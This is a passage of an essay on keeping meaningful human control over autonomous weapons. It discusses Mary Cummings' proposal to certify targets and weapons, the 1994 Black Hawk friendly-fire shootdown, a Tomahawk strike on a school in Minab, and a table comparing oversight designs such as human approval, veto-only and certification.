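Some weapons send pictures until impact, so a pilot can divert one that is heading for the wrong building. But in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Mary Cummings, the former fighter pilot who studied time-critical decision aids, argues that a stressed person with seconds to interpret a picture does not have meaningful control.

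One of her examples is the shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994. American F-15 pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. A controller aboard a radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the area, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the F-15s did not know this. The pilots had full authority to hold fire and looked at the helicopters themselves, but they did not know that American helicopters were in the area.

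Cummings would put human control earlier, in two layers of certification. Commanders would first certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers and the military would then certify that the weapon can identify and engage such a target significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks cruise missiles such as the Tomahawk already meet the second standard for fixed, well-mapped buildings. In 2019 she thought no system met it for moving or unexpected targets, because computer vision was too unreliable. The technology has improved since, but nobody has published tests that show whether it now meets the standard. American law now shields manufacturers from liability for accidents on the battlefield, and she would remove that protection.

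Tomahawks also struck the school in Minab. They appear to have hit the place that planners chose. If so, the second layer, the weapon, worked as intended, but the first layer, the choice of target, failed, and certifying a weapon does not correct that kind of error.

The second layer has its own difficulties. Cummings acknowledges that engineers cannot yet predict when a learned system will misidentify something. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticizes opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, and the same criticism applies to a certificate that gives one accuracy figure for every use. A certificate would have to state the conditions it covers, and it would lapse when an update or a new enemy tactic changed them.

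| Design | Who has the final say | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-moment protection, as in Auto GCAS | The machine, for a few seconds, unless the pilot overrides it | Physical dangers that everyone wants to avoid | Acts wrongly on false measurements |
| Human approval | A person, for each action | Decisions with time and independent information | Becomes a formality when either is missing |
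| Veto only | The machine, but only to refuse | Protected places and people that it can recognize | Does not recognize most civilians |
| Certification | Commanders and testers, before use | Weapons whose use stays within tested conditions | Conditions change, and the chosen target may be wrong |

A force can combine these designs. For a strike planned days ahead on a building, it could use a certified missile, have someone with separate sources confirm what the building is now, and let the missile abort if anything changes after launch. The Phalanx leaves no time for approval, so its safety depends on certification and on the mode the crew chose beforehand.
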